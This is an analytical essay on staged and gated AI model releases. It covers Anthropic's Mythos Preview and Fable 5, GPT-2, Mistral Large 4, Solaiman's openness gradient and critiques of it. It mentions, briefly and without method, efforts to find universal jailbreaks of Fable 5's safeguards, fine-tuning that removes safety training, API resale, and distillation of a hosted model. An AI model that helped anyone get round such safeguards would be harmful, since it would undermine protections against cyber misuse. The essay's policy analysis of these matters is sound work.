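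Anthropic had good evidence that the safeguards stopped ordinary misuse. In one partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used one of 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

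Anthropic lifted the restriction differently for different users. On the day it released Fable 5, it also gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The two are at the same level on Solaiman's gradient because both are available through an API, but they differ in who may use them and what the safeguards block. By October, Anthropic had set up three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. A later version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations.

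On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, as DW reported, and Anthropic took both models offline. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the Commerce Department had lifted its export controls. The suspension showed how much control a developer keeps over a hosted model and how a government can use that control, whereas nobody could have cut off access to LLaMA in this way. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which put into informal use a measure that NTIA had only listed as an option in 2024. OpenAI already limited unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

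### How many flaws got fixed

If the delay was meant to give defenders a head start, it had only partly done so by June. Openwall (2026), a computer-security project, quoted Anthropic's count from 22 May, less than three weeks before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches, about 12%, so waiting for most of the repairs would have delayed the release beyond that date.

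Other counts are lower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had earlier found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, compared with 421 in the company's headline figures.

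Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither figure includes the vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those repairs may be considerable. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, though the extra spending probably accounts for some of that.

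Human labour was the bottleneck. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It began sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which moved some of the work to people who are often unpaid. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

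GPT-2's partners mostly had to write papers, which they could finish within the nine months, but Glasswing's partners had to repair software all over the world, and a few months' delay allowed little more than a start on the worst flaws. The safeguards on Fable 5 reduce the danger from that model, but anyone with another model that can find the unpatched flaws can still exploit them.

### Is Mythos GPT-2 again?

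Several commentators compared the releases of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus said both followed the same routine of "scare, hype, release". He noted that some people who signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had later moved to Anthropic. In his view, a model that was called too dangerous in April and was on sale in June had never been that dangerous.

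The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on safeguards, and Fable 5 was released with them. Marcus's argument about incentives is stronger, since withholding a model attracts attention and Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. The Decoder sees a larger difference between the two cases, because OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 were mostly predictions, while Anthropic could point to particular flaws, such as one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous is good publicity, but thought the caution was probably justified this time.

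The two cases also differ in how quickly others could replicate the model. Outsiders had rebuilt GPT-2 before OpenAI finished releasing it. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is only a rough guide to how long other companies would need to match Mythos Preview, but it suggests that a nine-week restriction could meaningfully delay wider access to similar capabilities.

Clark is the most visible link between the two releases. As OpenAI's policy director in 2019, he described staged release to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. He was also one of Solaiman's co-authors on the report, and he later co-founded Anthropic. The company probably learned something from GPT-2, but its announcements of Project Glasswing and Fable 5 mention neither that model nor Solaiman, and Clark could have drawn on his own experience of the release rather than on her work.

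### Mistral Large 4

Developers can also release open-weight models in stages, as the French company Mistral did with its largest model, Mistral Large 4. Mistral opened the trillion-parameter model to the public through an API on 6 October 2026. In *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, Franzen (2026) reported that the company planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, and called the plan a "staged rollout". The weights were out by 29 October.

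This is close to the sequence that Srikumar and colleagues had recommended for the Partnership on AI in 2024, except that Mistral skipped the stage limited to trusted partners and let anyone try the preview.

Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks, which improved its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The testers therefore tested an earlier version than the one Mistral published. Extra training may well fix problems that testers find, but it can also change a model in ways they had no chance to examine.

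## Objections that the frameworks are incomplete or out of date

### Who chooses the testers

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview before the public, just as OpenAI had chosen the four institutions that studied GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University, had already criticised this kind of arrangement. It cites the 2019 report on GPT-2 and recommends that outsiders audit companies' proprietary models during a staged release. But it warns that developers who choose who gets early access can be accused of favouritism and of manipulating how the public sees their product. Auditors might also seem to risk losing access if they share unflattering results.

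The Stanford report therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board", with federal auditors as an alternative. The developer would still build the model and release it in steps, but the board would decide which people and organisations got early access, and would try to include many disciplines and parts of society. A tester who embarrassed the developer would not need its goodwill to test the next model. The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not specify who would appoint the board or why a developer would have to accept its choices.

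The worry is reasonable because OpenAI had the power to block its GPT-2 partners from publishing. There is no sign that the company suppressed anything, and the 2019 report includes findings that counted against release, but readers have to trust that OpenAI did not use this power.

One reply is that the developer knows the model best. Solaiman accepted this in the 2023 gradient paper, but added that judging a system's effects on society takes expertise that a single organisation rarely has. She also called for a new third-party body to bring developers, researchers and affected communities together. She clearly shared much of the concern, although the body she proposed would host discussions, while the Stanford board would choose testers.

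Others have since made similar proposals. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, suggested a review board to develop norms for giving researchers access to foundation models. Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), wanted governments to consider mandatory audits, partly so that developers could not give access only to auditors they favoured. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies, as a possible template for supervising AI auditors.

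In July 2026, some control over access to models did move from developers to the White House. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to two people familiar with the matter, officials were deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves and had often included major customers. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

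The government's role is the closest match to the board's function, but the government is not obviously neutral. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was unclear how a planned model review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The favouritism problem also recurs, with the government now choosing whom to favour. The rules were still secret in September, but according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the big companies had read them, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

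Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described reported plans by the three companies to set up their own body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would need strong protections against the companies' influence to count as a neutral third party. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control.

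The Stanford objection is valid against staged release as OpenAI and Anthropic have practised it. But the method doesn't require the developer to choose the testers, so a board would improve staged release rather than replace it.

### One scale for many choices

The gradient ranks a whole release by how open it is. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) argued that people who concentrate on model weights or release strategies may overlook the wider system that determines a model's benefits and risks. This criticism applies to Solaiman's scale, although they did not direct it at her. Their paper came out of a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, hosted by Mozilla and Columbia University.

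A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model might add a filter for harmful content, a user interface and a log of what people ask. Those additions can make the chatbot safer than the model alone or create new risks, and nobody can tell which just by knowing that the weights are open.

Basdevant and colleagues divide a system into layers, with computing infrastructure at the bottom, the model's data, code and weights in the middle, and the product people use at the top. Documentation, licences and safeguards can apply to any layer, and a developer can open each part to a different degree.

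Solaiman's gradient does not capture some differences between the most open models. The research group EleutherAI published 154 snapshots from the training of each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, which lets researchers study how a model changes as it learns. The gradient places Pythia at the same "fully open" level as any model whose developer has published all the components with basic documentation.

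Staged release also fits awkwardly among Solaiman's levels because it describes a change over time. The 2024 framework by Basdevant and colleagues handles it better by treating staged release, gating and hosting as separate attributes that a developer can combine. A company could, for instance, let vetted researchers fine-tune a model through an API during an early stage.

Solaiman had already conceded the main point, warning in the 2023 paper that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance" of a release's many components and details. The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats a level as a complete description, which Solaiman did not. A single scale is still practical because an official can place a model on it quickly, whereas the 2024 framework has dozens of parts and deliberately sets no requirements. That framework also focuses on models with downloadable weights, so it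 is less useful for comparing hosted ones.

Basdevant and colleagues list Solaiman's gradient first among earlier attempts to map openness and thank her for her input. They also describe a December 2023 policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues that split her downloadable and API levels into finer ones. These direct links to her work show later writers extending the gradient more than rejecting it.

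The closed end of the scale has become too coarse for a different reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which assesses what developers disclose, found that many models now go through long release processes, which can include internal use, testing by trusted outsiders and availability in certain products or countries before general release.

Problems can appear while a model is used only inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, saw failures that its existing tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. On Solaiman's gradient, the model was fully closed throughout. Solaiman had mentioned that a developer can close a system even to parts of its own organisation, but did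 not make this a separate level. That simplification was reasonable for systems that only produced text or images on request, but it is a bigger omission now that a model can take unwanted actions during a long task before any outsider has used it.

### Release and access

Solaiman herself made another objection, that the gradient describes only whether parts of a system are available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes those parts available, from access, which depends on whether people can actually use them.

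They analyse access along three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a system. Technical usability covers features such as interfaces, APIs and fine-tuning, and the skill needed to use them. Utility is whether the system is useful to a particular person, for instance whether it works in their language, accepts images or can handle a long document.

To show how this works, they compared two open-weight and two closed models that were among the best performers in early 2025. API prices are per million tokens (words or pieces of words).

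| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Minimum cost of chips to run it | $200,000 | $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
| API price, input | $5 | $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price, output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The hardware figures are based on the models' size. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes of memory in a compressed form and, according to the 2025 paper, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each. The original form takes up twice as much memory, and running it with the longest inputs requires 12 chips, or $300,000. These prices don't include servers or electricity.

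For $200,000, someone could instead have bought about 13 billion tokens of output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who could not afford the chips could use Llama through an API, but at listed prices that cost more than Claude. So a model near the open end of the gradient could be harder to use than one much closer to the closed end.

An easy interface also helps people with little technical skill misuse a model, whether or not its weights are public. Fine-tuning can remove safety training even from a closed model if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. As a system gains users, it also gains malicious ones, and the developer has more activity to monitor.

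Solaiman and colleagues revise the gradient but don't withdraw it. They start with the release decision, then ask who can use what the developer has released and how many people can do so. They still see value in releasing weights in stages on a set timetable, which they think can help people understand threats and trust the process.

One weakness of the newer framework is that it does not rank its many variables. Nearly every variable has both benefits and risks, and developers and policymakers are left to weigh them. But a developer can withdraw hosted access to a model and not its published weights, which is why Kapoor and colleagues distinguished models on that basis when they analysed marginal risk. The cost of chips is a much less durable barrier, because people can rent hardware, compress a model or train a smaller one to imitate it. The 2025 paper mentions small versions of DeepSeek's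 R1 model that run on a personal computer.

The objection is valid against using openness to measure who benefits from a model, but the older scale is still better for judging whether a developer can reverse a mistake.

### Was OpenAI too cautious with GPT-2?

OpenAI has since described its handling of GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, it explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could only practise for it by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gives GPT-2 as its example. It now expects gradual progress and favours iterative deployment, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

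Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the second-listed author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He denied that any of the caution rested on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

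Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 documents mostly support him. OpenAI said it was worried about harmful text, and the report's survey, detectors and bias tests do not depend on any theory about AGI. OpenAI also used what it learned from each model size when deciding whether to release the next, which is very close to the method it now recommends.

OpenAI is right that GPT-2's staged release was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models, since the company completed the release to give the field a "test case". But a developer can rehearse for such models without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

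It is harder to settle whether the caution was excessive. OpenAI saw no serious misuse of GPT-2, while the delay inconvenienced researchers and outsiders replicated the model anyway. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the worries look silly only in hindsight, since nobody knew in advance what the model would do. He thought the point of iterative deployment was to find out while the developer could still switch the model off. This applies only partly to GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back the larger versions but could not recall those it had published. His reply still answers the objection fairly well, because a harmless outcome does not show that it was unreasonable to check.

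Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought the new account put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company would stop shipping. In iterative deployment, a company learns from the public's use of one system before it builds or releases the next, whereas in staged release it restricts a system until it has learned something about that same system. Nolan noted that OpenAI did not mention staged deployment in its statement, and quoted Robert Trager of the University of Oxford, who said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. If a new model is very different from the last one, experience with the old model may not reveal the new dangers.

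In the same statement, OpenAI said it might limit a risky model to trusted users or test it in a controlled setting. It followed that pattern when it tested the long-task model internally in 2026, and it counted the trial as evidence for iterative deployment. In practice, staged release and iterative deployment overlap, as Brundage had argued.

OpenAI's objection gets the history of GPT-2 wrong. It also relies too heavily on GPT-2 as a guide for later releases, since that model turned out to be fairly harmless.

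### How much control hosting provides

Both of Solaiman's papers assume that a developer who hosts a model keeps considerable, but not complete, control over it. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that developers cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their login details, and the 2025 paper adds that people can steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software.

People can also resell access. The developer then sees requests from a legitimate account but may not know who is sending them. It can close the account once it notices, but the reseller may open another. Resale weakens gating most, because the developer has checked only the account holder.

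Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another model's outputs, is a different problem. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor with ordinary API access can try it too. By June 2026, the requests that Anthropic's safeguards looked for included attempts to copy Claude Fable 5's abilities. This shows that the company expected such attempts, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

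Hosting a model is less reversible than the gradient suggests, though this is an inference from how reselling and distillation work, and neither of Solaiman's papers draws it. Blocking a reseller ends that person's access, but blocking a distiller does not remove what the new model has already learned, so even a restricted stage can permanently give away some of the original model's abilities. If the distiller then publishes the new model's weights, those abilities reach the open end of the gradient without the original's developer having chosen to release them.

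Resale and distillation narrow the gap between hosted and downloadable models but do not close it. A distilled model imitates the original's behaviour but does not contain its weights, so it may perform worse. Distillation also requires many outputs, which gives the developer a chance to notice. And the developer of a hosted model can still cut off everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

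### Placing Mythos Preview and Fable 5 on the gradient

Anthropic's 2026 releases are a useful test of the six levels. Solaiman classifies a system by its first release, so Claude Mythos Preview falls under API access, with gating.

The release of Mythos Preview does not fit the 2023 paper's definition of staged release, which takes place over a predetermined period. Anthropic had made wider access depend on safeguards, not on a date, and the public model that followed nine weeks later was Fable 5, a new model of the same class. A looser definition, in which more users gain access while research continues, would include the whole sequence.

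| Date in 2026 | Position on the gradient | What the position does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: API, gated | Anthropic chose the users, mainly for defensive security work |
| 9 June | Fable 5: API, public. Mythos 5: API, gated | Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards |
| 12 June | Both closed to outsiders | Anthropic was responding to a government order |
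| 1 July | Fable 5: API, public | The government had lifted its export controls |

The levels do show that Anthropic never published the weights and so could take the models offline, which is the most important fact for safety. They are less informative about what people could do with the models. On 9 June the public gained access to the new model for most purposes, but an older model answers requests about hacking, so an independent researcher who wanted to study the new model's hacking abilities was hardly better off than in April. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2025 that filters on top of a model can give people a false impression of its performance.

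A usable description of these releases would have to state the release level, who could use the model, who chose those users, which safeguards applied, and on what date. The gradient supplies the level, and gating partly covers who could use the model.
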